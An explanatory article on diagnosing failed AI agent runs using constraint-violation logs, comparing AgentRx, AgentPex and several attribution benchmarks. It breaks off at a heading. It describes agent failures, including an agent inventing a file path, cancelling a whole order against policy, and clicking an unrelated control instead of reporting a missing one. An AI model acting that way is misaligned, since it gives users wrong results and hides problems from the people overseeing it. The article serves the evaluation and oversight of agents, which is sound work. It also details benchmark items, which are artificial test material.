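# Constraint Violation Logs as Evidence for Diagnosing AI Agent Failures, and Their False Positives

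## What does it mean to diagnose a failed agent run?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model pursues a goal by calling other programs, reading what they return and choosing its next action, often over dozens of steps. When a run ends in the wrong result, the developer has a long record of the run but usually no indication of which step caused the failure. Failure diagnosis, or failure attribution, means finding that step and naming the kind of error that occurred there. Engineers can do this by reading the record, but it takes twenty minutes or more per run. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to give this work to a second language model, called a judge.

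A judge can work from the record alone or also receive a violation log, which lists the rules the agent broke, each with a step number and supporting evidence. Software compiles the log by checking the run against the tools' descriptions, the written policies and what the agent had already seen. AgentRx, a diagnostic system from Microsoft, gives its judge such a log. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found in *AGENTRX* that the log often helps but sometimes misleads, because some entries are wrong and others concern errors that did not decide the outcome.

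### A run in an online shop

One of the runs that Barke and colleagues studied comes from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves the customers of a simulated shop while another language model plays the customer. The agent acts on the shop through tools, which are functions it can call to do things such as fetch a product's details or cancel a pending order. Each tool has a schema, a formal description of its inputs and outputs. The product tool, for example, returns a list of variants and marks each as available or not. The agent must also follow a domain policy, the shop's written rules, which require it to authenticate customers before giving them information and to get an explicit yes before it cancels or changes an order. The trajectory is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and tool outputs, and a prefix is the part of the trajectory up to and including a given step.

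The customer in this run asks about T-shirts. At step 3, the agent moves on to the answer without authenticating the customer. At step 7, it miscounts the available shirts in the product tool's output. The annotators recorded both failures and used the run as their example of a misread tool output. An automatic check could correctly flag either step, but only the flag at step 7 would direct an engineer to the error that the label describes.

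### Detection, localization and category

Diagnosis begins after a person or a test has decided that the run failed. τ-bench decides this by comparing the outcome with a reference solution, so any fault in the reference can lead to a wrong verdict. In another shop run, the task involved a black lamp, but the shop stocked several and the instruction did not specify which one the reference expected. Barke and colleagues attributed that failure to the simulated customer. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the airline tasks of τ-bench gives scores on a cleaned subset because some of the original tasks were faulty. A few were impossible for any agent to complete because they referred to past dates. An engineer diagnosing such a run may be searching for an agent mistake that does not exist.

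Localization means naming the step where the run went wrong. When several agents work together, it also means naming the agent responsible, which is easier. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that one agent may take many turns in a run, so a judge can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent.

A judge can find the step where a run failed and still name the wrong category of failure. In a third shop run, a customer wanted to drop a garden hose from a pending order, and the agent cancelled the whole order. That step is easy to find, but one could reasonably call the failure either a breach of policy or a wrong plan, because the agent had assumed that it could cancel part of an order, which the policy forbids. Barke and colleagues labelled it a wrong plan.

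### The critical step

Many failed runs contain more than one error, so localization needs a rule for choosing among them. Barke and colleagues look for the critical step, the first failure in a trajectory from which the agent does not recover.

A run by Magentic-One shows how much this choice matters. In that system, an Orchestrator directs specialised agents, including WebSurfer, which browses, and FileSurfer, which handles files. The task needed information from a research paper. The run comes from Who&When, a dataset of 184 annotated failures that Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected from 127 multi-agent systems. They place the failure at step 3, where WebSurfer could not reliably reach the documents.

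The run continued, and WebSurfer failed again at step 17, when it could not download and search the PDF. The Orchestrator acknowledged that the information was missing and gave the job to FileSurfer, which saved the paper in one place and then, at step 33, tried to open a nonexistent file at a path it had invented. The system did not recover from this error, so Barke and colleagues mark step 33 and classify the failure as invention of new information. An engineer who trusted the first label would work on web access and fallback strategies, which had already worked in this run. The second label points to how FileSurfer keeps track of its own files.

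The two groups also define their targets differently. Zhang and colleagues look for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would turn failure into success. Their test for a mistake at step *t* keeps everything before *t*, replaces the action at *t* with a correct one, and adjusts the later actions "accordingly to ensure correctness". Read literally, that adjustment also repairs the invented path at step 33 and any other later mistakes. Step 3 then qualifies, and it is the decisive error because it is the earliest mistake that does. Barke and colleagues' rule depends instead on what the agents did afterward in the actual run.

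Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a third definition in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, which introduces TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs. They mark the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable, meaning that every feasible continuation from that point fails. They also take agents' roles into account. If one agent invents a fact and, two steps later, a verifier whose job is to catch such inventions lets it pass, they blame the verifier, because the run was still recoverable until then. The AgentRx definition would instead mark the step where the fact was invented, since the run never recovered from it.

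Newer work has not settled on one rule either. *DeFA* (2026) has its judge check whether a correct alternative was feasible at each suspect step and would have rescued the run. If several steps pass, the judge compares how directly each explains the failure. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) instructs its judge to mark the first point at which the agent departs from what an ideal agent would have done, which tends to place the label earlier in the run. A judge's accuracy is always measured against one of these rules, and a violation log that is good evidence under one rule may be poor evidence under another.

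### The AgentRx benchmark

Barke and colleagues assembled 170 failed trajectories from four sources to test their system. The τ-bench runs involve a single agent and a simulated customer. The Flash runs involve a team of agents that follows a troubleshooting guide to investigate incidents in production services. The Magentic-One runs are open-ended web and file tasks, drawn at random from Who&When. The fourth source, RelWork, has the longest steps, averaging 393 tokens (word fragments) against 133 in τ-bench. The first version, from February 2026, had 115 trajectories and no RelWork, and Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents*, which announced the release, gives that count. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, produced the τ-bench retail runs in the first version, so their mix of errors may not match that of current agents.

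Annotators first marked every failure in a trajectory, including those the agent later repaired, and wrote a short description of each. They then worked backward from the final failure to the earliest one from which the agent had not recovered. In one Magentic-One run, they recorded 22 failures between steps 5 and 120. Most were repeats, in which WebSurfer missed the arrival time it had been sent to find or the Orchestrator proposed asking for it by email. The annotators named the first of the 22 as the root cause. Labelling all 170 trajectories took 62.5 hours, or about 22 minutes each.

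The annotators developed the categories in the same process, using grounded theory. In this qualitative research method, researchers start without fixed labels, describe each case, and group the descriptions until new cases no longer require new groups. The annotators ended up with nine categories. The percentages below give each category's share of critical failures in the first version of the benchmark.

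| Category | What happened | τ-bench | Flash | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction or plan adherence failure | The agent skipped a required step or added an unplanned one | 10.3 | 23.8 | 18.2 |
| Invention of new information | The agent used or altered facts without any basis in what it had seen | 0 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Invalid invocation | The agent called a tool with malformed or missing inputs | 3.4 | 0 | 0 |
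| Misinterpretation of tool output | The agent drew a wrong conclusion from a tool's or another agent's output | 24.1 | 33.3 | 34.1 |
| Intent–plan misalignment | The agent misunderstood the goal or its limits and planned wrongly | 24.1 | 0 | 9.1 |
| Under-specified user intent | Information that the task required was missing | 27.6 | 19.0 | 0 |
| Intent not supported | No available tool could do what the user asked | 6.9 | 0 | 6.8 |
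| Guardrails triggered | A safety policy or a website's access block stopped the agent | 0 | 0 | 20.5 |
| System failure | A tool or its connection was down | 3.4 | 14.3 | 2.3 |

Software can catch invalid invocations more easily than any other error, because a schema defines a valid call. An invalid invocation was the critical failure in one of the 29 retail runs and none of the 86 other runs. Misread tool output was common throughout the runs, and catching it requires a check that accounts for what the output meant for the task.

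### How far annotators agree

Barke and colleagues measured a mean pairwise Cohen's kappa of 0.89 between annotators on a sample of 30 trajectories. Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance; it is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce. A value of 0.89 is high, and other groups have found less agreement. Three annotators experienced in debugging such systems labelled TraceElephant. Before they discussed any cases, Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step. They then discussed the cases until they agreed on every label, so the finished dataset looks more certain than the annotators were at first. Annotators can disagree even on the coarser question of which phase a run went wrong in. Two annotators reached a kappa of 0.73 on that question in *From Assistant to Agent* (2026), a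 study of agents that probe computer systems for weaknesses.

These figures come from different runs and different instructions, so they do not rank the datasets. Runs that two groups both labelled allow a better comparison. Of the 44 Magentic-One trajectories that Barke and colleagues first took from Who&When, only 16 have the same step number in both datasets. Some of that gap must come from the difference in definitions, but some Who&When labels are uncertain even under its own definition. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 Who&When cases and judged the label uncertain in 14. In nine of those, the system had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own error. In five, two agents shared the fault; in one of them, the Orchestrator told WebSurfer to click a control that did not exist, and WebSurfer clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem.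 In seven, Ma and colleagues could find no clear error at the labelled step. Some cases had more than one of these problems. GPT-5, acting as judge, matched the label in 53% of the certain cases and 7% of the uncertain ones, so a judge's poor score can be partly due to the labels.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim et al., 2026) goes further and argues that one failure often has several valid attributions. For its benchmark, MP-Bench, three experts each reviewed 289 runs and marked every step they thought had contributed to failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. The paper attributes much of this disagreement to different ideas of what a correct run would have looked like. For example, if the agents begin by writing code, an analyst who expected them to search the web first will fault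 that step, but one who accepts starting with code will not.

The design of MP-Bench makes such differences more likely. MP-Bench deliberately gave its experts no guiding perspective and asked them for all contributing steps, whereas AgentRx asks for one. The 16.2% therefore does not show that people would disagree this much about the critical step if they shared a definition of it. TraceElephant's annotators did share one, so its 0.64 is better evidence, and it suggests moderate disagreement. An experiment by Ma and colleagues gives firmer support for allowing several attributions. They edited failed runs, restarted them from the edited step, and found that different corrections could each rescue the same run. In such a run, more than one step can fairly be called the cause, and a rule that picks the earliest is a convention.

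Some later datasets drop the single label. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) marks a set of contributing steps for each run. Others keep the single label but have models assign it, and the models also disagree. When three models judged 1,496 failed runs for *ReCast* (2026), they were unanimous on 766 and reached no majority on 384, which were then passed to people. When a violation log flags a step other than the labelled one, the flag may therefore mark an error that a competent engineer would have fixed first, and it should not automatically count as a false positive.

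### Measuring a flag

A constraint is a checkable statement that should hold at certain steps, and a flag is a check's report that the agent violated it at one of them. Four measures describe how well a check performs. To see how they relate, suppose a check runs on 1,000 steps and the agent violated the constraint at 20 of them. The check flags 16 of those 20 steps, along with 49 of the 980 steps where the agent satisfied the constraint.

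Recall is the share of real violations that the check catches, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of clean steps that it flags, here 49 out of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 16 out of 65, or about 25%. Precision is low despite the low false positive rate because clean steps outnumber violations by 49 to 1, so even 5% of them produces more false flags than there are real violations to catch.

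The likelihood ratio divides recall by the false positive rate. In the example it is 80% over 5%, or 16, which means that a flag is sixteen times as likely at a step with a violation as at one without. It tells a judge how far to move:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

Before the flag, the odds of a violation at a given step were 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. After it, they are 16 to 49, which is the same 25% probability. A likelihood ratio of 1 would have left the odds unchanged. Recall and the false positive rate are properties of the check, at least while the runs stay similar, but precision also depends on how common violations are. So a precision figure from one kind of agent may not apply to another.

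All four measures need a decision about what counts as a hit. Someone auditing compliance counts any step at which the agent broke the rule, while an engineer diagnosing a failure counts only the critical step, so the same flag can be right for the auditor and useless for the engineer. Retail runs in the first AgentRx benchmark had a median length of 36 steps. If every step in a run of that length is equally suspect at the outset, the odds that a given step is the critical one are 1 to 35. A flag sixteen times as likely to appear at the critical step as at any other would raise those odds to 16 to 35, a probability of 31%, which makes the flagged step a strong lead but still more likely wrong than right.

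Flags can be wrong in different ways, which need different fixes. A false flag reports a violation when the agent broke no rule. For example, if the agent had counted the T-shirts correctly but the check had picked the wrong number out of the agent's reply, the flag would be false, and a better check would remove it.

An off-cause flag reports a real violation that did not cause the failure. A flag on the missing authentication at step 3 of the T-shirt run would be an example. Better checking cannot remove these flags, because the violations are real. Long runs may contain many of them. In the first version of the AgentRx benchmark, annotators marked 295 failures across the 44 Magentic-One runs, and only one failure per run is critical. If a perfect checker flagged all 295 failures and nothing else, 15% of its flags would fall on a critical step. In the retail runs, which had 39 failures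 in 29 trajectories, the share would be 74%.

A weak flag is almost as likely when nothing is wrong as when something is, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. For example, a check that flagged every reply that left out some detail of a tool's output would produce weak flags, since good replies leave things out too. Inspecting one flag can't reveal this weakness, because the flag may be accurate about the omission. Measuring it requires a record of the check over many steps, including how often it fires when nothing is wrong. The AgentRx benchmark can be used to compare how often a check fires at the critical step and at the other steps of a failed run, but it contains no successful runs, so it can't show how often the check would fire in those.

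## How are checks generated from tools, policies and the run so far?

In AgentRx, a language model writes the constraints, some from the tools' schemas and the domain policy and others from the run under diagnosis. The quality of the violation log depends on what the model could see when it wrote each constraint, and on how the constraint turns an agent's free text into something testable.

### Converting the logs

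Agent systems record their runs in different formats, so AgentRx first converts each log into a numbered list of steps in a common format. A step can contain several events, called substeps, each with details such as the agent that acted, the tool it called and the resulting message or output. Substeps matter most in Flash, where Barke and colleagues number the steps according to the troubleshooting guide and each step averages eight substeps.

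The open-source version, which Microsoft announced on 12 March 2026, recognises logs from τ-bench, Flash and Magentic-One. For any other format, Barke and colleagues use a language model to convert the log. The checks read the converted trajectory, so if the conversion attached a tool's output to the wrong step, even a sound check could flag a violation that didn't happen. The software saves the output of every stage, and developers can run the stages one at a time, so they can read the converted trajectory and the constraints before any check uses them.

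### Global and dynamic constraints

Global constraints apply to every run in a domain. A language model writes them once, from the toolset S, which includes the schemas, and the domain policy P:

G = SynGlobal(S, P)

In the shop, one global constraint requires the customer to confirm a cancellation before the agent carries it out. A policy is optional. Flash and Magentic-One have none, so their global constraints come only from the tools' descriptions.

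Dynamic constraints depend on what has happened in the run. At step k, the model receives the toolset, the task instruction I, the prefix T(k) and the global constraints. It then writes constraints that should hold given what the agent has seen:

D(k) = SynDynamic(S, I, T(k), G)

A dynamic constraint might require the agent's count of available T-shirts to match the product tool's output. This constraint is needed only when a customer asks how many T-shirts the shop has.

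The constraints available at step k are the union of the two sets:

C(k) = G ∪ D(k)

Read literally, this formula includes a dynamic constraint only at the step where the model writes it. A constraint written at step 5 belongs to C(5) but not to C(12). A fact from step 5 can support a check at step 12 only if the model uses that fact again when it reads the longer prefix.

### Guards, assertions and the log

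Each constraint has a guard, which decides whether the constraint applies at a given step, and an assertion, which tests the step if it does. For a constraint c at step k, the result is:

eval(c, k) = (skip, no evidence) if guard(c, k) = 0

eval(c, k) = (satisfied or violated, e) if guard(c, k) = 1

Here e is the evidence for the verdict, such as the message that the check examined. The rule about confirming a cancellation has a guard that tests for a call to the cancellation tool. When the agent is only answering a question about sizes, the guard returns 0 and the checker skips the rule.

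A narrow guard also reduces the number of false flags from an unreliable assertion. Suppose an assertion wrongly reports a violation at 5% of the clean steps it tests. If it tested all 36 steps of a clean run, it would raise 1.8 false flags on average. If a guard restricted it to the four steps at which the agent changes an order, the average would fall to 0.2.

Barke and colleagues prescribe a constraint format in which the guard can specify a step number or range, a substep, the agent's role, a tool name and a text pattern. Software can match these surface features quickly. A guard can find every message that contains the word "T-shirt", but the assertion has to determine which of those messages give a count.

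One of the two forms of assertion is the programmatic check, which is code that reads the recorded fields and returns true or false. It suits errors like one in another shop run, where the agent tried to remove some items from an order by calling the modification tool without naming replacements. The tool requires replacements, so code can find the error in the call's arguments. Barke and colleagues' template requires every such function to contain at least one path that returns false, which rules out code that could never report a violation.

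A semantic check is a constraint written in natural language that a second language model evaluates. The template calls for a list of objective criteria and two to four specific events for that model to examine. The model therefore checks whether particular messages contain specific content, which is a narrower question than whether the agent behaved well.

The log V collects the violations:

V = {(k, c, e) : c ∈ C(k) and eval(c, k) = (violated, e)}

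The log leaves out skipped and satisfied constraints, so a step that passed ten checks looks the same as a step to which no check applied. The judge therefore cannot treat the absence of a flag as evidence that a step was sound.

One entry from a Flash run shows what the judge receives. The run involved KustoAgent, which queries operational data with Kusto, a Microsoft query tool. The constraint requires each query to appear already in the plan or the Orchestrator's instructions, and to target the computer cluster named in the incident. The check flagged step 2. The entry lists the step number, the constraint's name and type, the form of the check, a severity of "medium", a description of the test and the query itself. It also lists three failure categories that the violation might indicate: an invalid invocation, a failure to follow the plan, and a misunderstanding of the goal. The model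 that writes a constraint chooses these categories along with the test, so the log contains a suggested diagnosis as well as evidence.

### Types of constraint

The format asks the model to label each constraint with one of six types, or with "any" if none fits.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Schema | The tool returns valid JSON, a standard text format for structured data |
| Protocol | The agent makes only one tool call at a time |
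| Relational | The agent's count of available T-shirts equals the count in the product tool's output |
| Provenance | The path of a file that the agent opens appears in an earlier message or tool output |
| Temporal | The customer confirms before the agent cancels an order |
| Capability | The database agent runs only queries that its plan or instructions contain |

The JSON rule is Microsoft's example of a constraint from a tool schema, and the relational, temporal and capability examples come from Barke and colleagues' constraints. The other two examples illustrate what the type names suggest, because the format lists the types without defining them. The provenance constraint would catch the path that FileSurfer invented in the Magentic-One run.

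The types overlap, so one could call the confirmation rule a protocol as easily as a temporal constraint. The label does not change the test, which depends on the guard and the assertion.

### Recounting the T-shirts

The check on the T-shirt count shows how a programmatic constraint works in full. The agent had told the customer that there were 11 available T-shirt options. The guard selects step 7, the assistant's role and any spelling of "T-shirt" that its text pattern covers. The model then supplied a function in Python, a programming language, that does the following:

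1. It takes the text of the agent's message at step 7.
2. It looks for a number directly followed by the word "available" and so extracts 11. If it finds no such phrase, it takes the first number in the message.
3. It goes backward through the earlier steps to the most recent output of the product tool, which it recognises by the tool call in the step before.
4. It reads the list of variants in that output and counts those marked as available.
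5. It returns true if the two counts match and false if they don't.

The counts did not match, so the function returned false and step 7 was flagged in the log. The constraint lists only one candidate category, misinterpretation of tool output, and the annotators gave the critical failure the same label.

Once the function has the right inputs, its recount is exact, and a developer can verify it by reading the tool's output. Extracting the agent's count is less reliable, because the function has to find the relevant number in a sentence the agent wrote. If it falls back on the first number in the message, it may pick the wrong one.

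The function is also of little use in other runs, because it refers to T-shirts by name and its guard refers to step 7 of this run. If a customer asked about lamps, the language model would have to write another function. AgentRx can therefore check one claim in one run more precisely, but it has to keep generating new code that nobody has tested on other runs.

### Checking for the customer's yes

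The confirmation check is semantic. Its guard matches any call by the assistant to a tool that cancels, exchanges, returns or modifies an order, or that changes a customer's address. The check doesn't refer to a particular run, so it can apply to every customer of the shop.

When the guard matches, an evaluating model receives the policy, the task instruction, the tool call and a window of surrounding events. Its instructions direct it to the call itself, the customer's message just before it, and the agent's messages in the two or three preceding steps. It then applies three criteria:

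- Before the call, the agent described the specific action and gave the same order or user number that appears in the call.
- The customer then explicitly agreed, with words such as "yes" or "go ahead".
- For an exchange or a change of items, the agent also reminded the customer to confirm that the list of items was complete, and the call matches what the customer confirmed.

Suppose the agent asks the customer whether to cancel order 1001, the customer agrees, and the agent cancels it. The first two criteria pass, the third does not apply, and the constraint is satisfied. If the customer had instead asked how long a refund takes and the agent had cancelled anyway, the second criterion would fail. If the customer had agreed but the agent had cancelled order 1002, the first criterion would fail. In both cases, the flag would go on the step with the tool call, where the agent committed the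 violation.

Code could compare the order numbers, but it would have trouble recognising consent, because customers agree in many ways and a "yes" may answer some other question. The evaluating model can use the context, but its judgment may be wrong. It returns a verdict and its reasoning for each criterion, so a developer can see which message it relied on. One clear failure is enough for a flag, but a criterion marked unclear does not count as a failure.

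This check tests only whether the customer agreed to an action, not whether the action was right. In the garden hose run, if the agent had proposed cancelling the whole order and the customer had said yes, the check would have passed at the step the annotators marked as the critical failure.

### Generating from the whole run or from each prefix

Barke and colleagues tried two ways of generating constraints. In step-by-step generation, the model writes constraints at each step from the prefix T(k), as in the formula for D(k). In one-shot generation, it reads the complete trajectory and writes a single set of constraints that applies to every step. For a run of n steps, this means replacing T(k) with T(n) in the formula.

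The prefix includes step k itself, so when the model writes a check for step 7 of the T-shirt run, its input includes the agent's claim that 11 options are available. Both methods can therefore tailor a check to what the agent has just done, but only one-shot generation can also use what happened afterward.

Later steps can reveal what a check should cover, as another shop run shows. At step 27, the agent modified the items in a pending order, which locked the order, so the customer could not change a backpack as well when they later wanted to. A model that reads the whole run can use the backpack request to write a check on whether the agent had collected all the changes before step 27. If the model reads only the prefix, it would need to learn from the policy or the tool's description that a modification locks the order. The third criterion of the confirmation check addresses this risk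 without hindsight, because it requires the agent to ask whether the list of items is complete.

However, a model that knows how the run ended can write a constraint that the agent could not have known to satisfy. Such a constraint may help explain the failure, but a flag from it doesn't show that the agent broke a rule. The whole trajectory can also be too long for the model to use well. Barke and colleagues give this as the reason for one-shot generation's weak results on Magentic-One. It did better on the shorter retail runs, and it is cheaper.

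Only step-by-step generation can work while an agent is still running, because the complete trajectory does not yet exist. Barke and colleagues therefore describe it as closer to a real-world setting, although they tested both methods on finished runs. A check that runs only after step k is logged can report a wrong cancellation but can't prevent it. To prevent it, software would have to hold the tool call while the check runs. Global constraints are better suited to this because the model can write them before the run begins.

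### Accepting only explicit rules

AgentRx lets its model infer what should hold in a particular run. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) takes a stricter approach with AgentPex, which audits whether agents follow their instructions in both successful and failed runs. Sharma, Barke and Zorn tested it on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark with airline, retail and telecom tasks.

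AgentPex reads the agent's system prompt, which contains the standing instructions, and the tool schemas. From these it compiles four kinds of rule:

- Output rules govern what the agent writes, including its format, its style, when it should refuse and when it needs the customer's confirmation. One airline rule forbids subjective comments.
- Transition rules govern order and combination. For example, an agent that makes a tool call must not write to the customer in the same message.
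- Forbidden sequences are pairs of tool calls that must not follow one another, each with the reason for the ban.
- Argument rules state what a tool call must contain. They come directly from the schemas and need no language model to extract them.

For the other three kinds, Sharma and colleagues instruct the model to extract only what the source material states, adding no good practices or logical inferences, and to return an empty list if it finds nothing. A transition rule must use the exact wording of the source. The airline prompt produced 68 output rules and 36 transition rules.

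A person can check the extracted rules against the prompt, since each rule should correspond to a passage in it. Sharma and colleagues did this for one rule from each of ten extracted sets in the telecom domain. Nine were fully supported by the prompt. The tenth was also in the prompt, but the extracted version omitted the condition under which it applied. In AgentRx's terms, this was a constraint without its guard, which could produce false flags wherever the condition did not hold. They also took ten passages from the prompts and found nine of them among the extracted rules; the missing one concerned JSON formatting. These samples are too small to give a reliable error rate, but they suggest that a model can extract written rules fairly well.

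However, the instruction to stay explicit does not always seem to be followed. One of the forbidden sequences in Sharma and colleagues' examples bans cancelling a reservation directly after sending a certificate. The stated reason is that a refund must come after verification, which does not obviously forbid that pair of actions.

AgentPex also generates a plan for each task, listing the tool calls the agent should need, and predicts the final state. It has to infer both, since a system prompt rarely dictates the exact calls for a given customer. In one airline run, a customer with seven reservations asked the agent to find scheduling conflicts, then chose two bookings to cancel. The agent cancelled the right ones, and τ²-bench gave the run a perfect score. AgentPex flagged four messages that combined text with a tool call, and four remarks that were subjective or too polite, including one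 that the new itinerary "now makes more sense". The predicted plan also required the agent to fetch the reservations again after the cancellations, and AgentPex flagged it for not doing so.

The flag on messages that combine text with a tool call is based on a written rule. The flag on the missing verification shows only that the agent departed from the plan a model had predicted. Sharma and colleagues defend the extra step by arguing that tool calls can fail silently. That is a sensible reason to verify, but the agent's instructions do not require it.

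The two systems also apply their rules differently. For most kinds of rule, AgentPex gives an evaluating model the full set and the whole conversation, and the model lists the violations and assigns a score from 0 to 100. Code checks only the forbidden sequences, by comparing each consecutive pair of tool calls with the list. A language model checks even the arguments, although code could test many of the schema's requirements. Sharma and colleagues themselves recommend separating the rules that code can check from those that need judgment, as AgentRx does when it chooses the form of each check.

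AgentRx's design is more useful for finding a critical step because it tests constraints one at a time and ties each violation to a step. Its dynamic constraints can also cover facts that no prompt mentions. AgentPex has no check that recounts the T-shirts. Its airline rules forbid giving customers information that came from neither the customer nor the tools, and an evaluating model could treat a wrong count as a breach of such a rule. But the model would have to detect the error without a specific check for it, while comparing a long conversation with dozens of rules.

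AgentPex offers more assurance that its rules are legitimate, because a developer who doubts one of its output or transition rules can look for it in the prompt. A dynamic constraint in AgentRx may be based only on the model's idea of what should have happened. AgentPex can also reuse its extracted rules for every run with the same system prompt. However, it depends on what the prompt's author wrote down. If the author left out the requirement to read a tool's output correctly, a strict extractor won't produce a rule for it.

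Explicit extraction does not prevent duplicates either. The ban on combining text with a tool call is a transition rule, but a model may also read it as an output rule, and AgentPex would then penalise the same message twice. Sharma and colleagues note that one invented argument could likewise fail the argument rules, depart from the predicted plan and lead to the wrong final state. A reader who judged severity by the number of violations would overestimate how much had gone wrong.

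### What the judge does with the log

AgentRx's judge receives the task instruction, the full trajectory and the violation log. It can also receive a taxonomy checklist with yes/no questions for each failure category. For a misread tool output, the judge uses these questions to check whether the agent received a relevant output, whether it drew a specific conclusion from it, and whether that conclusion contradicts the output, omits a crucial part of it or contains a calculation error.

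Barke and colleagues give the judge the procedure their annotators followed. The judge scans the trajectory from the start until it finds a failure, then looks ahead for evidence that the agent resolved it. If it finds such evidence, it resumes scanning from the next step. Otherwise, it stops and names the failed step as the root cause.

In the T-shirt run, the judge would first reach the missing authentication at step 3. It would then look ahead and find that the agent authenticated the customer before giving out any personal information, which is why the annotators did not treat step 3 as the cause. The judge would move on to the miscount at step 7 and should stop there, because the agent never corrected it.

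Checks generated step by step can flag errors while an agent is working, but until the run is finished, the judge can't look ahead to see whether the agent recovers from them.

Barke and colleagues also describe the judge's task as choosing the first step whose violations are enough to explain the failure, meaning that correcting the step would plausibly have changed the outcome. The scanning procedure, which is the version in the judge's prompt, has no such condition. If the agent in the T-shirt run had never authenticated the customer, a judge that strictly followed the procedure would stop at step 3, because that failure remained unresolved. Under the other formulation, it would go on to step 7, since authentication would not have corrected the count. A flag on an unrepaired but harmless violation is therefore more likely to mislead the judge under the scanning procedure.

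The prompt warns the judge that some violations may be false positives and that others may be unrelated to the root cause. The judge may override a flag that the trajectory contradicts, and it may choose a step that has no flag. For example, if the T-shirt function had extracted the wrong number from a correct reply, the judge could compare the reply with the tool's output and dismiss the flag, but it would have to repeat the count that the check was meant to make unnecessary.

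By default, the judge names the step and the category in a single answer. In a variant, it chooses the step first and assigns the category in a second call. The candidate categories in the log help it choose a category, but it can pick another one or call the case inconclusive. Its answer contains the step, the category and a reason for the diagnosis and for the choice of step. The format has no place for rejected flags, so a developer who sees a flag at step 3 and a diagnosis at step 7 may not learn whether the judge rejected the flag as false, rejected it as irrelevant or overlooked it.

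## How much does a violation log improve diagnosis?

Barke and colleagues measured the log's contribution by running the same judge with and without it on all 170 trajectories of their later benchmark. The baseline prompt contains the trajectory, the definitions of the nine failure categories and the scanning procedure, and the other prompt adds the flags with their evidence. Both conditions used GPT-5 as the judge and ran three times. A step counts as correct only if it is exactly the one the annotators marked as critical. The results below come from logs whose constraints GPT-5 wrote step by step. Each cell gives the average without the log, then with it.

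| Domain | Runs | Step accuracy (%) | Category accuracy (%) | Mean distance from the critical step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 39 | 29.9 → 42.7 | 30.8 → 43.6 | 5.4 → 3.8 |
| Flash | 42 | 80.2 → 81.7 | 58.7 → 59.5 | 0.33 → 0.32 |
| Magentic-One | 44 | 32.6 → 34.1 | 35.6 → 41.7 | 22.5 → 14.9 |
| RelWork | 45 | 51.9 → 61.5 | 46.7 → 55.6 | 2.0 → 1.2 |

The log adds 12.8 percentage points of step accuracy on τ-bench and 9.6 on RelWork, but only 1.5 each on Flash and Magentic-One. Flash runs have just two to six steps, and the judge already finds the critical step four times out of five. Magentic-One leaves far more room for improvement, since the judge misses the critical step in two runs out of three, but the log hardly helps there. In the February version of the study, the log even lowered the judge's accuracy on these runs.

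The mean distance on Magentic-One fell by a third, so the log seems to bring some wrong answers closer to the critical step. A few long runs could account for this drop, since the longest has 130 steps and a judge that is 100 steps off in one run adds 2.3 steps to the mean over 44 runs. The distance also fell without a log, to 16.9, when Barke and colleagues had the judge choose the step and the category in separate calls, although the judge then found the exact step less often.

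### Five more runs out of 39

Over three rounds of judging 39 τ-bench runs, the judge was right in 35 of 117 judgments without the log and 50 of 117 with it, a gain of five runs per round. The gain was about four runs per round on RelWork and less than one on Flash and Magentic-One.

Barke and colleagues report standard deviations of 1.2 points for the τ-bench baseline and 1.5 with the log, both small next to the gain of 12.8. These deviations measure only how much the score changes when the same configuration judges the same runs again. The scores could differ by much more with another 39 failed runs. If the judge could diagnose about 43% of all such runs correctly, the share in a random sample of 39 would typically differ from that by about 8 points.

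Both conditions use the same runs, so a sample of unusually hard runs would lower both scores. The strength of the evidence depends on how many diagnoses the log corrected and how many it made wrong, which the averages don't show. Suppose it corrected five and made none wrong. If the log had no real effect, and each changed diagnosis were as likely to get worse as better, all five would change in the same direction 6% of the time. If it had corrected seven and made two wrong, the net gain would be the same, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance 18% of the time.

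Pooling the four domains gives a firmer result. The judge was right in 249 of 510 judgments without the log (48.8%) and 281 with it (55.1%), a gain equivalent to about 11 of the 170 runs. If adding the log corrected 16 diagnoses and made five correct ones wrong, chance would produce a split that uneven about 3% of the time. If it corrected 25 and made 14 wrong, the figure would be about 11%. The log therefore probably helps on average, but how much it helps in any one domain is uncertain. All the τ-bench runs also come from a single agent model, GPT-4o, with one attempt per task.

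One of Barke and colleagues' variants raises another doubt about the τ-bench gain, because it achieved most of that gain without a log, just by changing the order of the questions. The judge first infers the failure category from the whole trajectory and then looks for a step that fits it. Without the log, it found the critical step in 39.3% of τ-bench judgments, only four judgments short of the ordinary judge with the log. Adding the log lowered its score to 37.6%, so combining the two changes gave no further gain. On RelWork, however, the variant reached only 39.3% without the log, well below the ordinary judge's 51.9%, so it is not a general substitute.

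The log also takes more computation, which might by itself explain its benefit. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* offers some evidence against this. It gave judges up to three further turns to look for evidence they had missed. On one of its test sets, the 29 retail runs from the first AgentRx benchmark, this rereading did not produce the kind of gain that the log did. These runs were short enough that the judge had already covered most of the evidence in its first turn, and further turns often moved it to a wrong answer.

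Extra turns did help on a set of much longer records, with a median of 286,000 tokens per run compared with 7,200 for the retail runs. They raised the F1 score of the judge Opus 4.8, which combines precision and recall, from 0.471 to 0.608. It is not known whether a violation log helps a judge with records that long, and the small gain on Magentic-One, the domain with the longest runs, is not encouraging.

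### What the 75% figure measures

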